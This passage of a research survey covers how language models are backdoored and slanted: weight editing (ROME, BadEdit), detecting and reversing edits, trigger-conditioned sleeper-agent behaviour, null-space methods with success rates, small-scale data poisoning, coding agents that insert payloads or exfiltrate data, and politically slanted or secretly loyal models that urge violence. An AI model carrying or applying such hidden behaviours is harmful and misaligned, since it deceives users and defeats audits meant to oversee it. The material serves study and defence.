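Editing can also plant a behaviour that depends on a trigger. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who uploads an altered model to a hub and describes it as a good general one. A ROME key stands for one subject, but a trigger word can appear in any kind of sentence and has a different key in each. They therefore calculated several keys from 15 examples and, to protect normal behaviour, also edited in the correct answers to the same examples without the trigger. The edit took 120 seconds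 on GPT-2 XL and 380 on GPT-J. When the models classified reviews as positive or negative, the attack success rate was 100% for both, and accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed. Planting a similar backdoor in GPT-2 XL by fine-tuning took more than two hours and 67,349 examples, and reduced performance on other tasks more. However, Li and colleagues used rare words as triggers and assumed that the attacker could insert them into prompts later, which is difficult when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

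### Finding an edit in the weights

Anyone who has the original model can find an edit of this kind by subtraction. In the two-dimensional case above, W′ − W has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), both multiples of the edited key. The difference shows that somebody edited the model and which subject the edit concerned. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) develops this idea for real models. The paper presents it partly as a privacy problem, because companies use editing to erase personal data and the published update can reveal that data. It also proposes that auditors use the method to check that an update contains only the corrections its maker described.

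Subtracting GPT-J's public weights from PoisonGPT's would have revealed the edit, since PoisonGPT was presented as GPT-J. Subtraction is less useful when the publisher says the model has had further training, because a small edit is then hard to pick out from many legitimate changes. Quantization causes a similar problem by changing nearly every weight.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for edits without using the original weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, they took 600 tables that ROME had edited and trained another part of the model to name the inserted answer from the edited table alone. On GPT-J, this identified the answer for 97.6% of new edits, and for 94.4% when the kinds of fact edited were absent from the training. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 91.2% and 87.5%. The method works because ROME makes the new answer unusually prominent. It found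 the answer less than 3% of the time on AlphaEdit, a newer editing method that keeps its changes away from the directions used by the model's other knowledge.

Tracing also assumes that the table has been edited, which a user usually doesn't know. To test for editing, Youssef and colleagues split a table into components, ordered by strength, and removed the strongest ones step by step. At each step, they had the model continue 100 unrelated passages. An edited GPT-J table produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage, and an unedited one produced 1.37. For Llama 3 the gap was smaller, 1.84 against 1.36. These are averages, so a hub that wanted to screen uploads this way would first have to measure how often unedited models look edited.

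Other detectors examine a model's answers and internal activity. The benchmark study from 2026 reports that a small classifier could detect ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL. But *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (2025) points out that such classifiers need known edits to learn from and a list of facts to check. A tester who leaves the moon landing off that list will miss Mithril's edit. The classifiers also did worse on edits from MALMEN, a method that trains a separate network to compute the weight changes.

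Even a perfect detector of edits would not show which ones were malicious. The formula is the same whether v encodes a correction or a lie, so somebody has to recover the inserted statement and check whether it is true. Red Hat's *LLM Forensics*, a joint project with Brno University of Technology that began in 2025, starts from PoisonGPT and ROME. It aims to find the marks such edits leave in the weights and develop ways to tell malicious changes from harmless ones, but it has not yet reported results.

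### Undoing an edit

The same decomposition can remove an edit. When Youssef and colleagues deleted the strongest components of the edited GPT-J table, the inserted answer survived in about 2% of cases and the original answer returned in 80%. The original answer returned in up to 94% of cases on GPT-2 XL and about 63% on Qwen2.5-7B. The user doesn't need to know which fact was changed. On Llama 3, the treated models did as well as the edited ones on six standard tasks. Large batches of edits were harder to undo. After MEMIT inserted 1,000 facts, the best recovery rate was 59% on GPT-J and 47% on Qwen2.5-7B.

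The original answer can return because the edit often hides it without erasing it. Holmov and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT write an exaggerated signal into the model, and that later layers attend to this signal so strongly that the old fact doesn't reach the output. They trained a single mask, a pattern of weights to set to zero, on many edits. Zeroing 10% of the weights in the edited GPT-2 XL table made the model prefer the true answer again for 82% of edits not used to train the mask. When they applied the mask before editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%.

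Removing every edit from a model also removes any useful ones, such as an update naming a new head of government. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits and tried to undo 50 of them while keeping the rest. For ROME edits on GPT-2 XL, the model returned to its original prediction on 96% of the facts they wanted to reverse and kept its edited prediction on 74% of the others. For MEMIT edits on LLaMA3-8B, the figures were 59% and 55%. They assumed that somebody had already identified the bad edits, which is the harder task for most users.

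Ordinary fine-tuning can remove edits by accident. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that this happens even when the training data is unrelated to the edited facts. According to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), full fine-tuning removes a much larger share of edits than training a LoRA adapter does. AlphaEdit's edits, which are hard to trace, disappear more easily than MEMIT's. But users can't rely on fine-tuning to remove edits. In one test with 1,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-2 XL, the share that worked rose by 3.4 percentage points after full fine-tuning.

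The newest approach, described in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), leaves the weights unchanged. It trains a short prefix, a list of numbers placed before the user's question, to restore the answer a model gave before it was edited. Across three models, including GPT-J, and five editing methods, the prefix recovered 80% of facts held out of its training. A version written in ordinary text, which can be typed into a chat window, recovered 49%. Training the numerical prefix requires the original model, so it is less useful to someone who has only a suspicious copy. The method also raised factual recall in unedited models, by 54% on average, so a changed answer may mean only that the prefix brought out a fact the model had stored but did not usually produce.

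## Training in a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on

An edit like Mithril's makes the model give the same false answer to everyone who asks about the moon landing. An attacker who wants the model to misbehave only in certain conversations can train it on examples that show both the misbehaviour and the condition that triggers it.

Researchers had planted backdoors in image classifiers years earlier. For language models, much of the later work starts from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. One of their models answered normally until a marker appeared in the prompt, and then produced a fixed hostile sentence. Another wrote secure code when the prompt said it was one year, and inserted security flaws when it said it was the next. The researchers tested whether standard safety training would remove such behaviour, and it mostly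 did not. They weren't trying to pass the models off as safe, but they had the same full control over training as someone who tampers with an open model.

### Two ways of answering in one set of weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study on finding backdoors, describe what such a model has learned as a conditional policy:

pθ(y|x) = pᵗθ(y|x) if T ∈ x

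pθ(y|x) = pᵇθ(y|x) otherwise

- x is the input, y is a possible answer, and θ stands for the model's weights.
- pθ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to input x.
- T is the trigger, and T ∈ x means that the input contains it.
- pᵗ is the target behaviour, which is usually malicious, and pᵇ is the baseline behaviour.

The same weights produce both sets of probabilities. The file contains no separate program that checks for the trigger, so the formula describes the model's behaviour, not its structure.

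To make a behaviour depend on a trigger, an attacker trains the model on two kinds of example. Some contain the trigger and end in the target behaviour, while the rest lack the trigger and end in an ordinary answer. Training makes the model more likely to produce the answer in each example. If the questions are otherwise alike, only the trigger predicts which kind of answer follows, so the model will keep making errors unless its answers depend on the trigger.

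A simplified case shows how strongly training favours the condition. Let there be only two possible answers, the target and the ordinary one, and let a share q of the examples contain the trigger. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A model that ignores the trigger does best by giving the target answer a probability of q every time, and its average error is then:

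−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

A model that uses the trigger can reduce the error to zero, so this quantity is how much the error falls when the model learns the condition. It is 0.69 when half the examples contain the trigger and 0.20 when 5% do. It falls to zero when all of them do, because training then doesn't reward the model for waiting for the trigger.

The model can also learn to respond to a condition that the attacker didn't intend. If every triggered example is about programming and every ordinary one is about cooking, programming predicts the target behaviour as well as the trigger does. The model might then misbehave whenever someone asks about programming, even without the trigger.

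### Keeping the rest of the model intact

The formula does not specify how close the baseline behaviour stays to the original model's. The simplest way to keep it close is to include ordinary examples in the training data, but these mainly preserve the abilities they exercise.

Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, compared several methods of planting a backdoor in three open chat models. Each backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They scored the altered models on general instructions, common misconceptions and school mathematics, and averaged the share of the original scores that each model kept.

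Fine-tuning in the manner of *Sleeper Agents* kept between 81.2% and 92.2% of the original performance on average, but the damage was uneven. On Llama 3, the score for common misconceptions fell only from 52.2% to 49.0%, while the mathematics score fell from 74.6% to 48.8%, a drop that people using the model for homework would soon notice. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned model was also stricter than the original. It complied with only 1.8% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 33.1% for the original Llama 3. Some users might welcome the added strictness, but it would reveal that a model presented as an unaltered copy had been changed.

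Fine-tuning does less damage in some narrower cases. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained an adapter for a small model solely to recognise prompt injection, meaning text that tries to take over another model's instructions. Poisoning a small fraction of the training examples made the backdoor work almost every time, and the adapter did its ordinary job as well as before.

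An attacker can add a penalty for differing from the base model. The distance term in the total loss given earlier penalises changes in the model's answers, which are what users see. A cruder penalty limits the size of the change to the weights. It is easy to calculate, but a small change to some weights can do more harm than a large change to others.

Yin and colleagues combine the cruder penalty with a rule about where the weights may change. Like ROME, their method treats a table of weights as a store that receives keys and returns values. They collect the keys that ordinary inputs produce and look for directions in which those keys have almost no component. A change confined to these directions leaves the values for ordinary keys as they were. Mathematicians call the set of unused directions the null space, and the requirement is:

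ΔK₀ = 0

Here Δ is the change to the table, and the columns of K₀ are the ordinary keys.

In two dimensions, let all the ordinary keys be multiples of (1, 0), let the trigger's key be (0.6, 0.8), and let g be the shift the attacker wants in the trigger's value. The table below compares the smallest change that produces this shift with the smallest one that also obeys the rule.

| Key | Shift without the rule | Shift with the rule |
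|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the trigger | g | g |
| (1, 0), an ordinary input | 0.6g | 0 |
| (0, 1), an input missing from the sample | 0.8g | 1.25g |

The null-space rule protects every input that resembles the attacker's sample but increases the damage to inputs that don't. ROME's matrix C also shifts damage from common keys to rare ones, but it only reduces the effect on common keys, whereas the null-space rule removes it. Hardly any direction in a real model is completely unused, so Yin and colleagues treat the least-used ones as unused. They acknowledge that the protection may weaken when real users' inputs differ from the sample.

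The next table gives the share of benchmark scores that each altered model kept, followed by its attack success rate on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

| Method | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 86.7% / 41.0% | 81.2% / 44.7% | 92.2% / 51.6% |
| ROME edit | 90.9% / 10.3% | 85.9% / 26.5% | 97.7% / 9.9% |
| Null-space method | 97.0% / 60.0% | 98.6% / 53.5% | 97.2% / 45.7% |

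The ROME edit on Qwen2.5 did the least damage there, but it barely worked as a backdoor. The null-space method kept at least 97% of the scores on all three models, and its backdoor worked on roughly half of triggered requests. Earlier edits often taught a model only to begin with a phrase of agreement, and it then went back to refusing. Yin and colleagues instead shift the internal state that separates complying from refusing, and on Llama 3 the model then rarely went back to refusing.

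When Yin and colleagues dropped the null-space rule on Llama 3, the model kept only 61.2% of its scores. It also complied with 63.7% of harmful requests that had no trigger, up from 2.3%. A limit on the size of the change therefore did little by itself in this experiment. The result is weaker evidence about a penalty on changed answers, which they did not test in that comparison.

Microsoft researchers may have used a related idea in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, they planted a backdoor by changing a handful of dormant neurons. Ordinary inputs rarely activate such neurons, so changing them, like changing an unused direction, has little effect on ordinary answers.

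### What can serve as a trigger

Models trained to respond to a fixed trigger phrase often respond to parts of it too, so an attacker can't rule out accidental activation by choosing a phrase that nobody would type by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on a five-token trigger (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads) and then tried random subsets of the tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one case a lone punctuation mark was enough. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, often responded to three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. The researchers saw no clear link between a model's sensitivity to partial triggers and its size or fine-tuning method, so an attacker would have to measure that sensitivity for each model.

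Models can also generalise from a trigger phrase to similar phrases. Lelle trained an adapter with a trigger that referred to one of the numbered documents that define internet standards, and the backdoor then responded to a reference to any of them. The original phrase was chosen because it was rare, but network engineers would routinely type similar phrases that set it off.

The attacker still has to get the trigger phrase to the model, for example by typing it into a public chatbot or planting it in a web page or document that the model will read. Training on a fixed phrase also tends to make the model memorise it, so a scanner may be able to recover it.

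When the trigger is a topic, victims activate the behaviour themselves by asking about a particular party or product. This makes topics suitable for slanted answers. But a topic is a less precise trigger, as in the student-loan example, and testers who raise a common topic can activate the behaviour without knowing it is there.

A trigger could also be the length of a message or the position of a phrase within it. A length trigger needs no unusual wording, so an inspection for suspicious words would miss it. But ordinary messages may also be long enough to set it off. If 2% of them exceeded the attacker's limit, there would be an 87% chance that at least one message in a set of 100 triggered the behaviour. Companies also add their own instructions before the user's words, which changes the total length and may move a phrase away from the position the model learned. Requiring a phrase to appear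 in one place should reduce accidental triggering if the model is trained to respond only to the phrase in that position, but the results for partial triggers give some reason to doubt that such training always works.

The trigger can also be the situation an AI agent is in, an agent being a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a file editor or an email account. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes an experiment in which a researcher fine-tuned five open models with LoRA adapters. The models added a malicious payload every time they were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

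A model can recognise a file's location more reliably than a topic because the location is written out exactly, and nobody has to insert a trigger phrase into the conversation. A tester who tries the model on other software would not see the hidden behaviour. However, the attacker has to wait for a kernel developer to use the model for kernel work, and expert reviewers check kernel changes. If the model put a payload in every change, those reviewers would have many chances to find it.

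凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes another backdoor tied to file locations. Researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Anthropic trained Qwen3-type models from scratch, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the text. They then turned the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The attack succeeded 92.7% of the time on the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, and ordinary requests triggered the backdoor 0.0% of the time.

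That success rate is much less impressive than it looks, because the researchers ran each test 32 times and counted it as a success if any run produced the attacker's command. If every run had the same independent chance p of producing the command, then 1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927, which makes p about 8%. The chance probably varies between tests, so the average per run could be anywhere from 2.9% to 92.7%. An agent that works on similar files all day would still be likely to produce the command eventually.

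### Poisoning somebody else's training data

The poisoned documents in the Berkeley study represent text that an outsider might post on the public web for a laboratory to collect. Poisoning a model this way once seemed to require controlling a fixed percentage of its training data, which would have put the largest models out of an outsider's reach.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) summarises the experiment that overturned this assumption. As few as 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, which made the poisoned share proportionally smaller. Anthropic, which took part in the experiment, tested each model on 300 clean passages with and without the trigger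 and found that the attack was almost equally successful at every size.

The hidden behaviour was very simple, since the model only had to produce nonsense after the trigger. The result is strong evidence that an attacker does not need more poisoned documents for a larger model, but 250 documents might not be enough to teach a model to write convincing code with a subtle flaw.

The Berkeley group found that larger models were easier to poison. This may be partly because they saw more poisoned documents, as they would have at a constant share of 0.1% if they also trained on more text. The backdoor survived later training on clean data. An outsider's attack depends on this, because the laboratory will do much more training after collecting the text.

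Someone who tampers with a finished open model controls the training. They can test the result on benchmarks and ordinary questions, start again if it fails, and publish only a version that passes. The outsider gets one attempt, on a model they may never have seen, and cannot correct a trigger that turns out to be too broad.

An outsider who poisons a base model has wider reach, because the laboratory releases the model under its own signature and reputation, and every derivative starts from that model.

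Bullwinkel and colleagues add that poisoned data can enter a training set by accident. An honest volunteer might fine-tune a model on a public dataset that someone else has poisoned, then publish the result without knowing about the backdoor. Checking the volunteer's intentions or identity would not protect users in that case.

### Ten examples and under 100 dollars

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear tested how little money and effort it would take to make a tampered model. She is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the software security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). She described the experiment on X, and Antipov recounts it in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026).

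She began with a harmless change, fine-tuning an open model to write code in a different style. The model kept to the new style even when she told it to go back to the old one. She then used ten examples to train in a security flaw. The model regularly wrote code that could let an outsider run commands on the computer, even for kinds of request and subject areas that the examples had not covered. The work took about an hour and cost less than 100 dollars. She found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

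The experiment is better evidence about the cost of planting a behaviour than about the cost of hiding it. Antipov reports no attack success rate, false trigger rate or benchmark scores. A flaw that appears across many kinds of programming work effectively has a very broad trigger, so anyone who reviewed the code carefully would have many chances to catch it. A distributor who wanted a narrow trigger and an otherwise unchanged model would need more examples and a lot of testing. Even so, this would probably cost little compared with what a criminal could earn from one break-in.

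Planting a backdoor may not take much skill either. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities asked two AI agents to plant backdoors in open models that read images as well as text. The agents edited the weights without training the models, for under 30 dollars per backdoor, and in some cases changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights. They also designed the triggers, which were image patterns too faint for people to see. Attack success rates reached 100% in the best cases. The models had between half a billion and 4 billion weights, so the method may not work as well on the larger models that people use for programming.

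None of these experiments shows that criminals are doing the same. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published the same month as Paxton-Fear's test, found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It also warned of the lack of a reliable way to detect such tampering, which makes the absence of known cases less reassuring.

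### When the tampered model can act

A backdoor can make a chatbot mislead the person reading its answers, and it can make an agent run a command or send a file before anyone has read anything. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can each lead coding agents to run malicious code.

In a demonstration described by Antipov, David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, altered a model so that it stole data when it worked on drug development. The model sent the data out through an ordinary email tool without telling the user. Many known attacks on agents rely on a malicious instruction in a web page or document, which a filter can look for. Kaplan's model needed no such instruction, because the behaviour was already in its weights and the work itself triggered it. According to slabb in *The quietest backdoor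 runs on your own GPU*, the security company ProjectDiscovery showed in October 2026 that a cheaply altered coding agent could work normally until triggered and then steal credentials.

An attacker who wants to steal needs less concealment than one who wants to spread a slant. Spreading a slant takes many conversations, each of which might expose the model, while a thief may need only one. If people recognise the behaviour as suspicious one time in ten, it will appear nine times on average before anyone recognises it. Nine conversations would achieve little for a propagandist but could give a thief nine passwords. A thief can therefore choose a very rare trigger and still profit from it.

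An agent's actions also leave evidence that a slanted answer doesn't. An email it sends appears in the outgoing mail, and a command it runs appears in the computer's logs if the company keeps them. Access controls can help even when nobody has found the backdoor, because an agent that cannot send email or reach the company's passwords cannot give them away.

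## Political and ideological slant

A political slant is harder to prove than password theft or a factual error, because any one of the slanted answers could have come from a model that nobody tampered with. A stolen password leaves traces in a log, and anyone with a reference book can refute a false statement about the moon landing.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates political slant with two descriptions of the same speech. In one, the speech was well received but contained controversial claims. The other gives the same facts in reverse order. A fair writer might choose either. A model that always ends on the controversy for one party's politicians and on the applause for the other's is slanted, but a reader can discover this only by comparing many answers. The paper lists 38 such techniques, including adding caveats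 for only one side and judging its claims more sceptically.

A slanted model is harder to catch than one that produces a fixed output, because it writes a different answer to every question and all of its statements may be true. Someone who sees the same hostile sentence in two unrelated conversations has good reason to suspect a backdoor, and a scanner can search for that sentence.

### Spinning a summary

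Many tasks have several acceptable outputs. An accurate summary of a news article, for example, can be cheerful or gloomy. Earlier backdoors made a model give a wrong label or a set phrase. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, were the first to build an attack that exploits the choice between acceptable outputs. Their "spinned" model favours the acceptable summaries that suit the attacker, but only when the article mentions a chosen name. The method can't work on a task with one right answer, since any change to that answer would be an error.

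An attacker who wants a fixed output knows exactly what to train the model to write. Someone who wants a positive summary of every article about a new politician has no such text, and may find little existing praise to copy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solved this by attaching a second model, which rated how positive a text was, to the output of the summariser. They then trained the summariser to satisfy both the usual measure of accuracy and the second model:

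total loss = αA + (1 − α)B + (1/c)[αC + (1 − α)D]

- A is the error in summaries of articles without the name.
- B measures how far summaries of articles with the name fall short of the desired sentiment.
- C is the error in summaries of articles with the name.
- D measures how far summaries of articles without the name fall short of the opposite sentiment. It discourages the model from applying the spin everywhere.
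- α sets the balance between accuracy and sentiment, and c reduces the influence of C and D.

On BBC news articles, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3% when the name appeared, and stayed at 40.3% when it did not. The usual quality score, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2 on articles with the name, so someone who checked only that score would have had little reason to suspect tampering.

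Results were worse on other material. On articles from 38 news publishers, the positive share rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and the quality score fell by more than on the BBC articles. On patents, the spin also changed summaries that did not mention the name, reducing their positive share from 83.6% to 44.3%. The term D probably caused this, since it pushes ordinary summaries towards the opposite sentiment. When the researchers spun a small text generator, the second model rated 94.4% of its passages about the name as positive. However, a sample passage used the word "fantastic" again and again, so a high score from the second model does not guarantee that the text would seem natural to a reader.

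### An instruction that nobody typed

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, applied a similar idea to chatbots. Their altered model answers questions on a chosen topic as if the user had added an instruction, for example to describe Joe Biden negatively. They call this instruction a virtual prompt and define the behaviour as:

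M(x) = response to x ⊕ p, if x ∈ Xₜ

M(x) = response to x, otherwise

Here x is the user's question, Xₜ is the set of questions on the topic, p is the virtual prompt, and ⊕ joins two texts.

The method uses training examples to tie the sentiment to the topic. A stronger model answers questions with the instruction attached, and the altered model then trains on the questions and answers without the instruction, so it learns to give similar answers unprompted. The instruction appears nowhere in the chat or in the model's settings. Yan and colleagues mainly considered an outsider who poisons a developer's data, but they note that a dishonest developer might also prefer this method, because a written instruction can leak or turn up in logs.

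The researchers tested the attack on Alpaca, an early open chat model with 7 billion weights, by training it on 52,000 examples, 520 of which were slanted. They then used ChatGPT to rate the sentiment of the model's answers to 200 new questions on each topic.

| Topic | Negative answers, before and after negative training | Positive answers, before and after positive training |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% → 44.5% | 82.5% → 93.0% |
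| OpenAI | 6.0% → 72.0% | 82.0% → 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% → 32.0% | 35.5% → 73.0% |

Not every answer was slanted, and doubling the number of slanted examples hardly increased the slant. Yan and colleagues explain that some questions, such as one asking for Biden's main achievements, leave no room for it. Asking the altered model to avoid bias also had almost no effect on the sentiment.

The altered models scored about as well as the original on general questions but gave worse answers on the chosen topic. GPT-4 rated the original's answers about Biden at 7.3 out of 10 and the negatively slanted ones at 5.3. The stronger model's rating fell by about as much when it received the instruction openly, which suggests that the bias itself lowered the rating. Users do not see these ratings, and the researchers found the bias hard to identify when they read the answers without consulting other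 sources, though they did not test this with ordinary readers.

A single negative answer about abortion is weak evidence that a model has this slant, because the altered model is about three times as likely as the original to give one. If one model in a thousand on a hub had the slant, seeing one negative answer would raise the chance that a particular model had it from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

### Topics, trigger words and the quality of the training text

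Das and colleagues considered an attacker who controls the training. They ran more than 1,000 evaluations on the same three topics, mostly with Llama 2 (7B), and slanted between 5% and 100% of the training examples.

The researchers compared three methods that slant every answer on the topic with two that slant an answer only when the question also contains chosen words. A newer model, GPT-5-nano, rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the ratings by ten. The table gives averages over the three topics for negative slants, in models whose training examples were all slanted. CROW, in the last two columns, is a removal method.

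| Method | What switches the slant on | Negativity | MMLU | Negativity after CROW | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | – | 0.13 | 46% | – | – |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.39 | 46% | 0.46 | 39% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.42 | 42% | 0.11 | 31% |
| Preference training (DPO) | Topic | 0.34 | 31% | 0.19 | 32% |
| Composite backdoor (CBA) | Several words together | 0.33 | 44% | 0.14 | 41% |
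| EmbedX | Any of several linked words | 0.22 | 42% | 0.19 | 38% |

Preference training shows the model a slanted answer and an ordinary one to the same question, and rewards it for preferring the slanted one.

Das and colleagues conclude that topics generally work better than trigger words for negative slants. The averages support this, but the comparison isn't quite fair because virtual prompt injection used answers written by GPT-4, while the other methods used Llama 2's own. When half the examples or fewer were slanted, virtual prompt injection averaged 0.37, while ordinary fine-tuning on a topic averaged 0.14, barely above the unaltered model and below both word-triggered methods. The quality of the training text may therefore have mattered more than the kind of trigger.

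Someone who plans to give the model away wants ordinary examples in the training set, but with ordinary fine-tuning the slant took hold only when the set had none. Das and colleagues did not test whether the slant then spread to other subjects.

Virtual prompt injection kept the MMLU score at 46% in every setting. Preference training did much more damage. One of its models had a negativity score of 0.61 on Biden, the highest in the study before the researchers applied any removal method, but got only 21% on MMLU. Guessing on its four-choice questions would give about 25%. Few people would keep using such a model long enough for it to influence them.

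### Why negative slants seem easier

The original model scored 0.13 for negativity. None of the positively slanted models scored below 0.10, while the negatively slanted ones often reached 0.4 or more. Das and colleagues explain that the original model was already positive about all three topics, so there was little room to make it more so. They also found that it had higher perplexity on the positive training answers than on the negative ones (7.24 against 5.39 for Biden), which suggests that it had to change more to learn them.

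The rating scale probably exaggerates the difference. It measures only negativity, so a score of zero can mean anything from no criticism to open support. A model could switch from neutral descriptions of a politician to glowing ones with almost no change in its score.

The earlier results on Alpaca also favour the explanation that training has a larger effect when the original answers leave more room for change. Only 35.5% of Alpaca's original answers about abortion were positive, and positive training added 37.5 percentage points, while negative training added 22. An attacker may therefore find it quite easy to add praise for a person or cause that the original model describes neutrally, but hard to measure any gain where the model already gives mostly praise.

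### What it costs to remove a slant

CROW continues training the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that backdoors cause irregular jumps. It removed the slant that ordinary fine-tuning had planted, but the MMLU score fell from 42% to 31%. It failed against virtual prompt injection, where average negativity rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the MMLU score fell by seven percentage points. The unaltered model's MMLU score of 46% appears to have been measured without CROW, so CROW itself may account for part of these losses.

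Trying to remove a positive slant could even create a negative one. One model trained to speak well of abortion had a negativity score of 0.15, so the attack had not worked. Applying CROW raised the score to 0.36. A user who applied CROW to this model as a precaution would have introduced a slant that nobody had planted.

CleanGen, the other removal method in the study, worked much better. It runs a trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces words to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability than the trusted one does. Negativity fell to between 0.11 and 0.19 in all the negatively slanted models, and MMLU scores stayed between 44% and 47%. But the user must have a trusted model and keep both models in memory. Someone with a trustworthy copy of the base model could use that instead, unless the derivative has a skill that the base model lacks. In that case, CleanGen might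 remove some of the skill along with the slant, since both change the derivative's word choices.

### A slant that spreads

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found that a slant can spread far beyond the subject of the training examples. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had another model answer them from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry and factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's checks on training data. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 on the three sets of answers.

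The right-leaning copy moved right and the left-leaning copy moved left on criminal justice, the environment and several other subjects that the examples had not covered. Even the balanced answers moved the model slightly to the right. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a buyer who tested only ability would have missed the change.

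Graham and colleagues measure the spread with two quantities, which they call breadth and amplification. For each question p and subject k, a judge model places the answers on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift is the difference between the average scores of the fine-tuned model and the original:

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned) − s̄ₖ(p, original)

The shift on a subject is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original's. If the original averaged 0.60 on questions about policing and the fine-tuned model averaged 0.41, the shift would be −0.19. Breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift differs reliably from zero. Across subjects outside economics, the shift averaged −0.186 for the right-leaning copy and +0.168 for the left-leaning one. The shift extended to everyday matters such as holiday plans and food, but hardly affected answers to questions with no political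 associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing.

Amplification is how much further a model shifts when it is fine-tuned on a dataset than when it is prompted with examples from it. To measure the prompted shift, the researchers showed the original model five of the training examples and asked it to answer in the same way. On economics, the two shifts differed little. On other subjects the fine-tuned models moved further, and five right-leaning examples in the prompt produced only a small part of the shift that training did. Someone can therefore use a few examples to estimate which way a dataset will push a model without fine-tuning it first, but will probably underestimate how far.

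Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write such answers and then answers other questions as that person would, but they have not established the cause. One of the stranger results came from questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original model chose the option on the right 47% of the time, compared with 54% for the right-leaning copy and 42% for the left-leaning copy.

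This spread is a risk for an attacker who wants a narrow slant. Someone who hoped to shift opinion only on taxes would publish a model that is also slanted on policing and holidays. Extreme answers are a greater risk, because a user who saw one might well share it, and others would then start testing the model. For example, when the researchers asked about the work of the political scientist Charles Murray, a right-leaning version attributed 70–80% of the gap between Black and white IQ scores to genes, a claim the original model had dismissed.

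GPT-4.1 is a closed model, so nobody could publish these copies on a hub. The researchers repeated the experiment on Google's open model Gemma-3 (12B) and found smaller shifts in the same directions (−0.04 and +0.09). Spill-over this small would be much harder to notice in conversation. Adding an equal amount of ordinary training data to the GPT-4.1 experiments also reduced the effect. The left-leaning copy kept about half its shift, and the right-leaning copy still leaned reliably on only two of ten subjects.

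A developer can cause the same spread by accident. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved it almost as far to the left as the left-leaning economics answers did. The developer could describe such training data truthfully and still not know that the model's politics had changed.

### Favouring one politician

An attacker can also limit a model's political behaviour to narrow circumstances. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, altered three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to serve the interests of one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved as ordinary assistants.

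| Model size | Behaviour appeared when it should | Stayed off without the extreme views | Stayed off for other politicians | Divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 nats |
| 7 billion weights | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 nats |
| 32 billion weights | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 nats |

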